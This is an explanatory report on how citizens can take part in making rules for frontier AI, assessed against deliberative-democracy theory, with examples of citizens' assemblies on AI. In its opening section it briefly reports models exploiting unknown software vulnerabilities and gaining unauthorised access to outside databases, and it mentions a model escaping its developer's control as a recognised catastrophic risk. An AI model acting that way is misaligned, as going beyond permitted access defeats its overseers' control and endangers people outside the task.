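# Public participation in the rules for frontier AI, and what deliberative democracy requires of it

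## Who writes the rules for frontier AI, and where the public can enter

Public participation in the rules for frontier AI means involving ordinary citizens in making the laws, codes and agreements that govern the most capable AI systems. These rules are recent; the European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and California's governor signed the first US state law on catastrophic risks from AI in September 2025. Much of the argument over who should have a say in them draws on deliberative democracy, a school of political theory whose members hold that people who must live under a decision should be able to reason about it together before it is made.

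### Frontier AI and the companies that make it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a developer is a company that trains them. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, debug software and answer questions about chemistry, while a narrower program might only read X-rays. Because the frontier keeps moving, legislators need a fixed threshold they can enforce. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A machine performing a billion billion operations every second would need a little over three years to do that many. The law places its heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, those whose revenues, together with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the preceding year. Wharton's *Developments in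 Accountable AI* says the law reaches "the OpenAIs, Anthropics, and Googles of the AI industry".

Few companies develop frontier models because training them is so expensive. A statement reproduced in the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 put the companies' spending on training at hundreds of millions of dollars. An earlier California bill, SB 1047 of 2024, which never became law, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million, according to California Assembly analysts. Few universities or small firms can spend that much.

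A rule for frontier AI therefore binds a handful of companies, while the harms it addresses could fall on almost anyone. SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, which legislators defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Only certain types of incident count, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, points to models that have already exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

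Companies also talk of "democratising" AI, often in a sense that has little to do with rules. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, separated four meanings of the phrase: wider use of AI, wider participation in building it, a wider spread of the profits, and democratic control over decisions about it. These can conflict. If the public chose to restrict access to a dangerous model, for example, fewer people could use or modify it. Public participation in rules belongs only to the fourth meaning, since access to a free chatbot gives users no say over how its developer tests it.

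### Four kinds of rule

Rules for frontier AI come in four kinds: statutes, delegated rules (regulations, and official codes or standards that carry legal weight), agreements between governments and companies, and the companies' own policies. The first two kinds are formal rules. A channel is a route by which citizens' views can reach the people who make a formal rule.

California's SB 53, a state law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws that are also built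 on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In *United States*, an overview for the law firm Baker McKenzie, Tam writes that New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and that annual independent audits begin in Illinois in 2028.

The US Congress had passed nothing comparable by early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation regime and would let the government block dangerous models. They judged the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, to be the strongest because it would require models to meet safety standards set by the government. Congress would vote on whether to require those standards, and officials would write them later.

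That division of labour produces delegated rules, which are the codes, technical standards and guidelines that an agency, a standards body or an expert group writes when a statute leaves the detail to someone else. The leading current example is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts completed in 2025. Although the code is voluntary, it counts as a formal rule because it gives developers of general-purpose models detailed guidance on how to meet their binding duties under the AI Act. Developers that decline to follow the code must still satisfy the Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the Act applies to companies that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based. The paper also argues that the discretion left to developers, and industry's involvement in setting standards, could weaken the limits on AI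 agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little human supervision).

California has begun to delegate too. Two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 set up a state register for AI auditors, kept by the Government Operations Agency, and a voluntary government credential for some of them. Nine days later, Newsom brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year and convened experts to recommend how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

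The third kind of rule is an agreement made directly between a government and companies. In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) accepted safety controls. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), described the accord as "nonbinding", so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law.

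Lastly, developers write policies for themselves. These can settle matters of wide public interest, such as who gets to use a model. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was restricting its Mythos model to selected partners, including large technology companies and banks, and had just added 150 organisations to the list. The most important of these policies for safety is the frontier AI framework, in which a developer sets out which capabilities it considers dangerous, how it tests for them and what it does when a model has them. The major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily before SB 53, as the California Legislature noted in its findings.

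SB 53 ties this last kind of rule to the first. California now requires a developer to have a framework and comply with it, but the developer still chooses the thresholds. It may also change them, provided that it publishes any material change and its justification within 30 days. Ziosi and her co-authors defend this approach, which they call "trust but verify", as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules that might quickly go out of date. Companies design the risk practices because they hold most of the technical expertise, and government bodies check their claims. A citizen who persuaded a legislator to vote for SB 53 therefore helped to make the thresholds public and binding on the developer, but not to decide where they lie.

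### Being polled, being consulted, deliberating and deciding

Ways of taking part differ as much as the rules do, and people who promise "public input" may mean any of them.

Polling is the form of participation that demands least of citizens, since pollsters only collect and count the opinions people already hold. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll from the US midterm elections of November 2026 in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) read the exit polling as an apparent mandate to act on AI, but added that the shape of any action was still unclear. A result like this can support little more than that, because it shows members of Congress that voters care, but not whether those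 voters would rather license new models, audit them or stop them.

In a consultation, an authority publishes a proposal or a question, accepts written replies from anyone for a set period, and then makes the decision itself. People who reply can give reasons and propose wording, which a poll seldom allows. But they select themselves, and answering forty technical questions is easier for an organisation with a legal department than for a nurse or a bus driver.

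Deliberation is discussion in which people give reasons, hear others' reasons and may change their minds before a decision. Its best-known form is the citizens' assembly, in which residents chosen by lot to resemble the population hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Assemblies and panels on AI have already met in the United States, including the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI and the Utah Common Ground Panels (Rose, 2026, *Toward Representative AI Governance*). Assembly members learn far more about a question than poll respondents do, but they usually have no more power over the outcome, because their recommendations bind nobody unless an authority has agreed in advance that they will.

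Citizens decide, in the sense of having the final say, when they elect representatives or vote on a measure themselves. American voters did so directly on a subject close to AI in 2026, when they passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, by Crowell & Moring's count. Those measures concern the buildings that house the computers and do not settle what a developer must test before it releases a model.

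Most citizens never take part in a consultation or an assembly, and other people speak for them or against them. Civil society means organised groups outside government and business, such as rights groups, unions and research non-profits. Lobbying is the effort to persuade legislators or officials to adopt, change or drop a rule, usually through direct contact and often by paid staff. Civil society groups lobby too. In California's 2026 session, the state's union federation sponsored a bill to stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, and the business group CalChamber led the opposition, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. The governor signed the bill. By contrast, Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying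 had weakened SB 53 before it passed.

### Where the public can enter

The table lists each kind of rule, the people who decide it, and how citizens can reach them. The last column covers only whether those people must reply; officials and companies may also reply voluntarily.

| Kind of rule, with an example | Who decides | The public's entry point | Must the authority answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
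| Statute (California's SB 53) | Elected legislators, usually with a governor's or president's signature | Elections, contact with legislators, testimony at hearings, ballot measures in some US states | No duty to reply to an individual citizen; voters can remove the legislators |
| Delegated rule (the EU Code of Practice) | An agency, standards body or expert group acting under a statute | Written consultations; places for civil society groups in the drafting | Sometimes. US federal agencies must generally respond to significant comments on binding regulations; voluntary codes and standards often carry no such duty |
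| Agreement between government and companies (the White House accord) | Government officials and company executives | None of its own; only indirect pressure through elections, legislators and the press | No |
| Company policy (a developer's frontier AI framework) | The developer | Contact with the company; exercises that the company chooses to run | No, though under SB 53 a large developer must publish its reasons for a material change |

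A statute that lets the public contribute may still require officials to do very little with what they receive. Under SB 53, any member of the public can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. The Office "shall review" reports from developers, but it "may review" reports from the public. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so a resident who files one cannot use that law to find out what the developer filed about the same event. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed account of a security failure could help the next attacker, but the exemption makes it easier for citizens to give the state information than to get it back. Developers must also include a way for people to contact them in the report they publish with each new frontier model, but that clause does not require them to reply.

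The same statute overrides any rule that a California city or county has adopted since the start of 2025 specifically on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Residents who find the city council easier to reach than the state capitol can no longer get such a rule there. Another entry point may open at state level in 2027, when California's Department of Technology is due to begin advising legislators on whether to change the law's scope. According to a California Legislature summary, its advice is to reflect technical developments, international standards and "stakeholder engagement", a phrase broad enough to cover consulting a panel of residents or meeting only with company lawyers.

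Few people with power over these rules object to public input in principle. In June 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, welcomed an executive order from President Donald Trump and said that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions, informed by technical expertise and broad stakeholder input", Fortune reported. But Rose, who worked on public engagement at Meta, writes that many early exercises in public input on AI were considered "nice to have" and were easy to keep separate from the decisions that mattered. He proposes that the public set values and priorities while experts handle the technical implementation.

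The appealing division between technical choices and choices about values is hard to apply to frontier AI rules, because some of the most technical choices are also choices about values. How capable a model must be at helping to build a weapon before its developer holds it back is partly a question for biologists and engineers, but it also depends on how much risk other people should have to bear. Developers currently make that judgment in documents they write themselves. Where does citizens' input change a rule, and where does it stop having an effect?

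## What deliberative democrats require before a rule counts as legitimate

Evidence that public input changed a rule does not show that the public had a fair say in it, since a trade association's letter or a chief executive's phone call can also change a rule. Deliberative democrats have tried since the 1980s to state what else legitimacy requires. They consider a rule legitimate only if the people living under it, including those who argued against it, have good reason to accept it, so even a legally valid statute can fall short.

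Deliberative democrats have not agreed on the details. The philosopher Fabienne Peter calls the exact requirements of legitimacy unsettled, though she thinks there can be little dispute that they include some form of political equality. But the main accounts overlap enough to provide practical tests.

### Habermas's discourse principle and the two tracks

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas published the most influential of these accounts, *Between Facts and Norms*, in German in 1992 and in English in 1996. He based it on what he called the discourse principle, under which a norm (a general rule about how people ought to act) is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in a rational discourse. In a rational discourse, anyone may make or challenge a claim, and the participants decide based only on the quality of the reasons.

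The word "could" means that the reasons for a rule would have to hold up if everyone affected were able to question it. Habermas did not require each person's actual agreement, which no rule would ever get. A rule fails if it survives only because its likely critics never heard of it, or kept quiet because they feared for their jobs. "Everyone it might affect" is also broad enough that, for a rule on catastrophic risks from frontier AI, it could include people in countries whose citizens have no vote in the place that adopts the rule.

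Habermas (1998) explained why even a conscientious official cannot apply the principle alone. Kant had assumed that a person could judge whether a rule was acceptable to all by imagining herself in everyone else's situation. Habermas thought this could work only among people whose lives and interests were much the same. Where these differ, each person has to examine the rule from her own understanding of herself and the world, and the others have to hear her conclusion.

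Habermas applied the principle to statutes by requiring that citizens be able to assent to them through a legislative process that is itself open, argumentative and set up by law. In his account, legislators argue about what works and what kind of community they want to be, as well as about morality, and sometimes they bargain. He accepted a bargain between clashing interests if the parties had an equal chance to put pressure on one another. He also accepted majority votes, as pauses in an argument that the losing side may resume.

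Millions of people cannot hold such a discussion in one room, so Habermas divided the work between two tracks. One is the informal public sphere, which includes conversations at work, newspapers, campaign groups, churches and unions. It has no chair and cannot issue binding decisions. The other consists of parliaments and similar bodies, whose members follow set procedures and must reach decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he had already sketched this model at the end of his early work on the public sphere, after describing how small discussion societies gave way to mass publics in which ideas became commodities.

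On this model, a legitimate law takes shape in four steps. First, people notice a problem in their own lives or work, talk about it and form associations, and journalists bring the argument to a larger audience. Second, parties and legislators take up the argument, because they face elections or are persuaded by it, and test it in committees and debates. Third, the legislators enact a law. Fourth, the law binds the administration, whose officials may choose efficient means but may not replace the legislators' aims with their own. Habermas described this sequence as the conversion of communicative power (the force that shared convictions gain when citizens form them freely) into administrative power (officials' capacity to carry out and enforce decisions).

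He took risky technologies as evidence that the sequence can start outside the centre of power, where he said it should. Nuclear energy and genetic engineering were among his examples of issues that intellectuals, concerned citizens and dissenting professionals raised long before governments or large organisations did. He thought people outside the centre are often quicker to notice a new problem.

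Power can also circulate the other way. Officials draft the bill that suits their department, organisations with money and staff supply the wording, and legislators ratify the result. Ministers and companies then seek public support for something already settled. Habermas used the term "social power" for the influence that organisations draw from their position in the economy and society. He accepted that organised interests exist, but objected to their steering decisions without having to go through public argument and parliamentary procedure. Theorists of business power add that a company may not need to lobby, since governments depend on its investment.

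Habermas, who borrowed much of this account from the sociologist Bernhard Peters, conceded that much of everyday government is routine and that nobody could debate all of it. But he held that citizens must be able to intervene in that routine when a matter becomes important and contested. An investigator can therefore look for which way influence flowed. Of two identical clauses in a safety law, one may have begun in a public campaign and the other in a company's legal department, and an investigator can tell them apart only by using the record of drafts, meetings and submissions.

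Habermas gave citizens a modest role for a theorist of radical democracy, since they influence decisions through the public sphere but elected representatives make them. In *Complexity, Pluralism, and the Constitutional State*, Bohman remarked that Habermas's book might surprise many of his faithful readers because it embedded radical democratic principles in constitutional institutions and did not defend participatory democracy directly.

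### Cohen's ideal procedure

Habermas described how opinion should travel through a large society, while the American philosopher Joshua Cohen described the discussion itself. In *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989), Cohen held that outcomes are legitimate if and only if free and equal people could reach them by reasoned agreement. He set out an ideal procedure with four conditions.

For Cohen, the participants must be free, meaning that they regard themselves as bound only by the results of their deliberation and by the conditions that make it possible. No prior authority can have fixed the answer for them. They must also be able to act on the result, so they are not free if the organiser can quietly drop whatever they conclude.

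Deliberation must also be reasoned, meaning that people give reasons for what they propose, support or criticise, and accept or reject proposals on the basis of those reasons. Cohen expected this to affect what people want as well as what they say. Someone who cannot find a reason for her proposal that would persuade anyone else may begin to doubt the preference behind it.

Equality has a formal and a substantive side. Formal equality gives everyone capable of deliberating the same standing at each stage, from setting the agenda to proposing solutions and making the decision. Substantive equality means that the existing distribution of money and power must not shape anyone's chance to contribute. If two people each have three minutes at a hearing but only one has a research department, they are equal only in the formal sense. Cohen therefore argued for public funding of political parties,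 through which people without wealth might overcome some of their political disadvantage.

Finally, the participants aim at consensus, looking for reasons that persuade everyone committed to the process. Cohen acknowledged that they might not find any, in which case they vote under some form of majority rule. He said that a vote after a sincere search for shared reasons differs from one that only adds up what people wanted at the start.

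No legislature meets these conditions, and Cohen did not expect one to. He offered the procedure as a model that institutions should mirror as far as they can. Much of the early research on deliberation judged institutions against this model and marked them down wherever they fell short.

### Why one forum cannot do the work

In *Deliberative Systems*, edited by Parkinson and Mansbridge (2012), the political theorist Jane Mansbridge and seven co-authors argued that judging forums one at a time is inadequate, because no single forum, however well designed, can deliberate enough to legitimate most of what a democracy decides. They proposed judging the system as a whole as well as its parts. They defined a system as a set of partly interdependent parts that divide the labour, so that legislatures, courts, newspapers, campaign groups and conversations between friends each do something that the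 others do less well.

They named three functions that such a system should perform. The epistemic function is to produce opinions and decisions informed by facts, logic and a proper weighing of the relevant considerations. The ethical function is to promote mutual respect among citizens. The democratic function is to include people on equal terms. They added that no citizen may be systematically excluded without a justification that all citizens, including those excluded, could reasonably accept.

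Judging a practice in isolation can produce the wrong verdict because it misses the effects on the wider political system. Heckling in the British House of Commons breaks most rules of good discussion, but Mansbridge and her co-authors point out that it rewards members for finding holes in the reasoning of a government that otherwise controls nearly every decision. A well-run forum can also do damage. They cite Parkinson's research on British health policy, where citizens' juries scored fairly well on deliberative standards and gave the wider debate a focus, but also displaced and weakened existing advocacy groups. Parkinson also found that authorities tended to use such exercises low in the policy hierarchy.

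The obvious danger of this approach is that, with enough ingenuity, one can find a useful function for anything, including a secret meeting or a smear campaign. The scholars who proposed it saw this and insisted on weighing benefits against drawbacks in each case, though they left the detailed criteria for later work. The political theorist Peter Stone also finds a gap in their list of functions. He argues that they equate the democratic function almost entirely with inclusion, whereas critics of mini-publics implicitly appeal to popular sovereignty, the idea that the people should rule, which a system could fail to achieve even if it heard everyone.

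The Australian political theorist John Dryzek came closer to closing that gap by starting from a map of the system's parts. He distinguished six:

- Public space is where people communicate with few restrictions on who may speak or what they may say. It includes the media, social movements, public meetings and online argument.
- Empowered space is where people make binding collective decisions. A parliament is the standard case, but a court, an international negotiation or an expert group that writes an official code can belong here too, whether or not anyone elected its members.
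- Transmission covers the ways in which arguments get from public space into empowered space, such as campaigns, testimony, consultations and personal contact.
- Accountability runs in the opposite direction, from the people who decide to the public.
- Meta-deliberation is deliberation about the system itself, for example about whether an expert group ought to have a particular job at all.
- Decisiveness is the degree to which the other five parts determine what happens. If a parliament debates superbly while a president and a few companies settle the matter elsewhere, the system has little of it.

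In *Global Democratization* (2011), Dryzek uses "accountability" in an unusually literal sense, to mean giving an account. On this view, the threat of losing an election is only one way to obtain an account. This helps with rules that unelected people write, since voters cannot remove an expert who drafts the rules but can demand an explanation from her.

The British participation charity Involve adapted his map to the United Kingdom in *Room for a View*, which lists seven components and a sign that each is working well. Transmission, for instance, works well when the full range of views reaches the people who decide. In *Deliberation's domain extends well beyond Parliament*, Dryzek (2015) replied that any democratic system, in any time or place, should largely be seen as a deliberative system.

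Mansbridge and her co-authors defined the deliberative system more broadly than Habermas had. They included corporate decisions that respond to public argument or feed into it, such as companies' agreements to end sweatshop conditions. A developer's safety policy counts by this definition, even though it is not a formal rule. But it does not replace lawmaking, because a developer can answer its critics thoughtfully and improve its policy without citizens taking any part in making a law.

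### Young's activist: why sit down with the powerful?

Many campaigners distrust deliberative democracy. The political theorist Iris Marion Young presented their objections in her 2001 essay *Activist Challenges to Deliberative Democracy* (published in Portuguese as *Desafios ativistas à democracia deliberativa*, 2014). The essay is a dialogue between a deliberative democrat, who wants opponents to reason together, and an activist, who thinks that reasoning together under unequal conditions mostly benefits those who already have power.

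The activist's first objection is that officials and executives routinely deliberate, politely and with reasons, in meetings closed to other people. Young's example is the World Trade Organization's 1999 meeting in Seattle. Her deliberative democrat can easily reply that publicity, accountability and inclusion are part of the theory, and that she would join the protest outside.

The activist argues that opening a hearing to everyone is not enough, because people still need to hear about it, get time off work, find child care and understand the procedure. Young reports that when Oregon consulted widely on its health programme for people on low incomes, the participants were largely white, middle-class and healthy. In Seattle, officials hastily added a meeting for non-governmental organisations, but some who attended found that the agenda was already fixed and that they had very little time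 to speak. The deliberative democrat concedes the problem and proposes to work within these processes, persuading organisers to spend money and thought on reaching people who would otherwise stay away.

The activist also complains that even a representative group may have to choose among options that injustice has already narrowed, and this is harder to answer. Young describes a county that offers an anti-poverty group seats on a welfare advisory board after the US welfare reform of 1996. The board may discuss where to put local offices but cannot add any, and it has no control over eligibility or the budget. The activists decline because they believe joining would lend their good name to a policy they consider unjust from the outset, and they pressure the state legislature instead. A frontier AI panel could face the same choice if officials asked it to improve the wording of a reporting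 form after legislators had left the danger thresholds to the developers.

Young thought that deliberative democrats who recommend deliberation under present inequalities had no satisfactory answer to this, but she did not conclude that people should give up on deliberation. She wanted democratic theory to affirm both deliberation and activism while admitting that the two usually cannot take place together (Drake, 2007, *Group Difference and Institutional Accommodation*).

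Fung (2005), in *Deliberation Before The Revolution*, proposed rules of conduct for handling that tension. His deliberative activist keeps fair deliberation as the goal, presumes good faith until opponents show otherwise, tries persuasion before pressure, and then uses no more pressure than their refusal to deliberate warrants. On this view, a boycott meant to open a closed meeting can be consistent with deliberative democracy. Mansbridge and her co-authors similarly allow that greater inclusion may require less civility. They add that aggressive protest can damage later discussion, so its defenders have to show that it brought in missing voices or information.

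These replies answer the complaints about access fairly well. They answer the complaint about narrowed options only if someone in the system can reopen the options, which is a good reason to take Dryzek's meta-deliberation seriously. *Why Can't We Have It All?* (Robertson 2001) reads Young's essay as a proposal to revise deliberative theory by adding strategies for exposing structural inequality. On this reading, Young showed that a fair discussion can still give an unfair result if it addresses the wrong question.

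### Mouffe's case for conflict

The Belgian theorist Chantal Mouffe objected to the goal of consensus. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000) she argued that conflict over values and power is permanent, and that no procedure, however fair, can produce a consensus without excluding someone. In her view, any consensus is a temporary victory for one side, which then describes its own position as reasonable and its opponents as unreasonable. Her alternative, agonistic pluralism, aims to turn enemies into adversaries who accept each other's right to fight for their views. Adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality but interpret those values in incompatible ways.

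She also warned that when mainstream parties stop offering real alternatives, people take their political passions to movements that treat opponents as enemies. The warning partly applies to frontier AI. A panel whose facilitators reward agreement might settle on "balanced transparency" when half of its members want to license every model and the other half want no new law. The recommendation would hide the disagreement that legislators most need to know about.

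Dahlberg, in *Exclusions of the Public Sphere Conception*, discusses a related criticism, that theorists who define the public sphere by a universal norm of deliberation fail to account for whom that norm excludes. He explores how more sophisticated deliberative theory can answer it. One reply is that deliberation can expose exclusions, because someone who finds the terms of a debate unfair can say so, give reasons and ask the others to change them. Mouffe could answer that those already marked as unreasonable will not get a hearing. But a person who objects to an exclusion must still explain to others what is wrong with it, which means giving reasons.

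The two camps also disagree less about consensus than their labels suggest. Habermas and Cohen both expected votes and left the minority free to go on arguing. Adversaries, as Mouffe describes them, share principles and respect each other's standing, which is close to the mutual respect that Mansbridge and her co-authors want a system to promote. Pineda (2014), who outlines the debate in *Enacting democracy*, admits to overgeneralising. Mouffe's remaining objection supports a sound practical rule that organisers should publish the disagreements along with the recommendations, and that nobody should treat unanimity as proof of quality.

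### Should experts write the technical rules?

Some people accept the requirements above for taxes or schools but still want specialists alone to set the danger thresholds for frontier models. An error could kill people, and some of the evidence is too dangerous to publish. A resident who spends four weekends on the subject will still know less than a specialist with twenty years in the field.

Mansbridge and her co-authors accept that every decision-making body of any complexity relies on experts, and that experts facing life-and-death questions sometimes need protection from the ignorance and short-sightedness of others. But delegating decisions to experts also carries risks, because they may follow the fashions of their discipline or their own interests, and are especially likely to overlook the experience of marginalised groups.

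The authors' example is Cook County Hospital in Chicago, which in 1955 had to choose between enlarging its main site and building a second branch. It consulted experts on everything from parking to where to put advanced equipment, and decided to build the branch. Spokespeople for the city's African American community objected. The public hospital was racially integrated and the private hospitals in the chosen area were not, so a new public branch there would undercut a planned campaign to force those hospitals to integrate. The experts may have been right about matters such as parking, but they had never considered the effect on that campaign.

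In the same volume, the philosopher Thomas Christiano develops a general form of the division Rose proposed for AI, in which citizens choose the ends and experts choose the means. Mansbridge and her co-authors warn that work on the means often raises new questions about the ends. Suppose engineers find two tests for dangerous capabilities. One is cheap but misses one case in ten, and the other misses one in a hundred but delays each release by three months. No one can decide from these figures alone whether the extra safety is worth the delay.

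Habermas argued that technical competence justifies administrators' power when they apply a law's aims, but not when a statute is so open that they must in effect make law as they carry it out. In that case, he held, the administration needs its own forms of public participation. *Deliberating Like a State* (Dean, 2023) makes the broader point that administrators use significant discretion both in policy offices and at street level, so nobody can understand the legitimacy of a modern democracy without looking at them. The argument applies at least as strongly to an outside group that writes a code for an open-ended statute.

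Cooper (2023) argues in *Bridging Deliberative Democracy and Deployment of Societal-Scale Technology* that a small group of expert developers cannot adequately foresee the risks of a technology used across whole societies, let alone speak for everyone affected. He does not think gathering users' reactions makes up for this. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it invited feedback, but users could only approve or disapprove of a single answer and suggest a better one. They could not discuss with each other where the system should be deployed.

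Citizens can check experts without becoming experts. Rival specialists can criticise the work, and people who understand both the specialists and the public can explain it. Residents chosen by lot can also study a question on behalf of everyone else. The Citizens' Assembly in British Columbia met on many weekends over a year to choose an electoral system, which then went to a referendum. Its organisers screened out people with a material or pressure-group interest and used balanced materials. Mansbridge and her co-authors think this gave other citizens grounds to trust conclusions they could not fully check. Theorists disagree about how far such trust should go. Hélène Landemore would let bodies of this kind make decisions, while Cristina Lafont objects that everyone else would have to defer to them blindly.

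The expert objection therefore supports a large role for specialists in drafting and testing, but not an unchallenged one.

### Six tests, and an invented rule to try them on

The six tests in the table condense the conditions above into questions to ask about a real rule. The list is this report's own, and none of the theorists proposed it in this form.

| Test | Question | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|
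| Inclusion | Could the people whom the rule affects take part, or have someone speak for them? | Only people who follow the agency's website know about the process |
| Equal voice | Did participants have a comparable chance to influence the result, whatever their money or connections? | Companies get private meetings and residents get a web form |
| Public reasons | Did people defend their positions in public, with reasons that others could weigh? | A company gets its way by threatening to leave |
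| Independence | Were the agenda, the evidence and the organisers free from control by those with a stake in the outcome? | A developer picks the questions and the witnesses |
| Uptake | Did public input change the formal rule in a way that one can trace, and that would not have happened otherwise? | Officials announce a "change" that was already in their draft |
| Answerability | Did the authority say which recommendations it accepted or rejected, and why, and can anyone challenge the answer? | A letter thanks everybody for their valuable contributions |

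The inclusion test comes from Habermas's "everyone it might affect" and from the democratic function of a deliberative system. Equal voice draws on Cohen's substantive equality and Young's complaints about access. Nearly all the theorists call for public reasons. Independence is meant to prevent the steered circulation that worried Habermas and the narrowed options that Young described. Uptake and answerability correspond roughly to Dryzek's decisiveness and accountability. The list has no test for consensus, because a fair process may end in a split vote. It also omits mutual respect, which matters but can seldom be judged by an outsider from documents.

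Suppose that a parliament requires developers to report on the safety of their models and leaves the details to a new Model Safety Office. The office drafts a rule: 30 days before releasing a frontier model, a developer must send the office the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities and publish a summary. Officials take written comments for eight weeks. They also convene 60 residents chosen by lot, who meet for four weekends and ask for three changes: 60 days' notice, reports of near misses (tests in which one safeguard failed and another held), and a summary that a person without technical training can follow. The final rule requires the near-miss reports and the readable summary but keeps the 30 days' notice.

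The office does reasonably well on inclusion. It pays the residents, covers child care and uses quotas for age, sex, region and education. But the process excludes people abroad who would suffer from the same accident, and a national agency can reduce that exclusion but probably not end it.

The process looks worse on equal voice, because the office's diary shows 22 meetings with developers and one with the residents. Under the systemic approach, another part of the system can make up for some of this imbalance. For example, a parliamentary committee could call in unions and patient groups and question officials about the diary. If no committee does so, the panel cannot make up for the imbalance, even though it is well designed.

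The debate over 60 days shows what counts as a public reason. In its published comment, a developer writes that a longer wait would keep urgent security fixes from users. Others can examine and dispute that claim. In a private meeting, the same developer says it will release its next model abroad if the office insists. Officials may be prudent to consider the threat, but it gives the residents nothing to examine.

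The result on independence is mixed. Two of the five specialists who addressed the residents worked for developers, because few other people have run such tests. The office disclosed this and also invited critics of the industry. Its decision before the first weekend is more troubling. It told the residents that they could discuss what developers report but not whether a bad report should stop a release, a restriction that might have led Young's activist to walk out.

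Identifying uptake requires checking what caused each change. The readable summary appears in no draft before the residents' report, and nobody else had asked for it, so the panel very probably caused that change. The clause on near misses also first appears after the report, but an internal memo from four months earlier shows that officials had already planned to add it. The residents may have strengthened the officials' resolve, but without evidence that the plan was in doubt, the clause does not count as uptake.

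The office publishes a reply to each recommendation, which does much to make it answerable. It rejects the 60-day period on the developer's grounds that security fixes would reach users late. One of the residents reads this and notices that the office could have exempted security fixes and applied the longer period to everything else. She can take this specific argument to her member of parliament, who can ask the office to explain its decision and, if the explanation is poor, propose amending the law.

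## Citizens' assemblies on AI and what became of their recommendations

Organisers in Switzerland, Belgium and the United Kingdom have convened small groups of citizens to discuss AI since 2023, and a further assembly, on digital technology, is meeting in Brussels at the end of 2026. Assemblies can be more inclusive than most other channels because organisers choose the members by lot and can pay them to attend. But the published accounts of these assemblies report no change to a formal rule for frontier AI that began with one of them.

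### From the invitation to the report

Organisers usually start by posting invitations to thousands of randomly chosen people. Those willing to attend reply with basic facts about themselves, such as age and education, and the organisers draw the panel from these volunteers. The Belgian government held a panel on AI in 2024, while it chaired the Council of the EU. Organisers sent 16,200 letters and received 1,170 positive replies for 60 places (Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, 2024). They paid each member €320, arranged child care, and offered a hotel room to anyone living more than 100 km from Brussels. All 60 turned up, and only three later dropped out.

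The members then hear from specialists and question them. They work in small groups, each with a facilitator who keeps the discussion orderly and makes sure quieter people get to speak. They bring their drafts back to the full assembly. At the assembly for French-speaking Switzerland, which met for four days in November 2025, members had eight clusters of issues by the end of the second day and cut them to five on the third. On the last day they settled the wording of their proposals while staff edited the text on a large screen, as EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes.

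Members usually vote on each proposal. The Belgian report also records dissent, including one man's objection that charging polluters for AI's environmental costs would mainly punish research and development. Members then hand their report to an authority, which may or may not have promised to respond.

### Drawing the panel

Suppose 500 people volunteer for a panel of 60. Graduates make up 30% of the population but 60% of the volunteers, so the pool contains 300 graduates and 200 other people. A simple lottery would give each volunteer a 12% chance of a seat and would seat 36 graduates on average, twice their share of the population. The organisers therefore set quotas of 18 graduates and 42 others. A graduate's chance falls to 18 in 300, or 6%, while other volunteers' chance rises to 42 in 200, or 21%. The panel matches the population on education, but a volunteer without a degree is three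 and a half times as likely to get a seat as a volunteer with one.

Real panels have quotas for several traits at once, and each person counts towards all of them. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues studied ten real panels, each with four to eight kinds of quota, in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (2021). The older software filled the seats one at a time, choosing at random among people who seemed unlikely to make a later quota impossible to meet. It usually found a valid panel, but it did not control each volunteer's chance of selection. In nine of the ten cases, it gave some volunteers almost no chance. The largest pool had 1,727 volunteers for 110 places, so the average chance was 6.4%, but the lowest individual chance was at most 0.03%.

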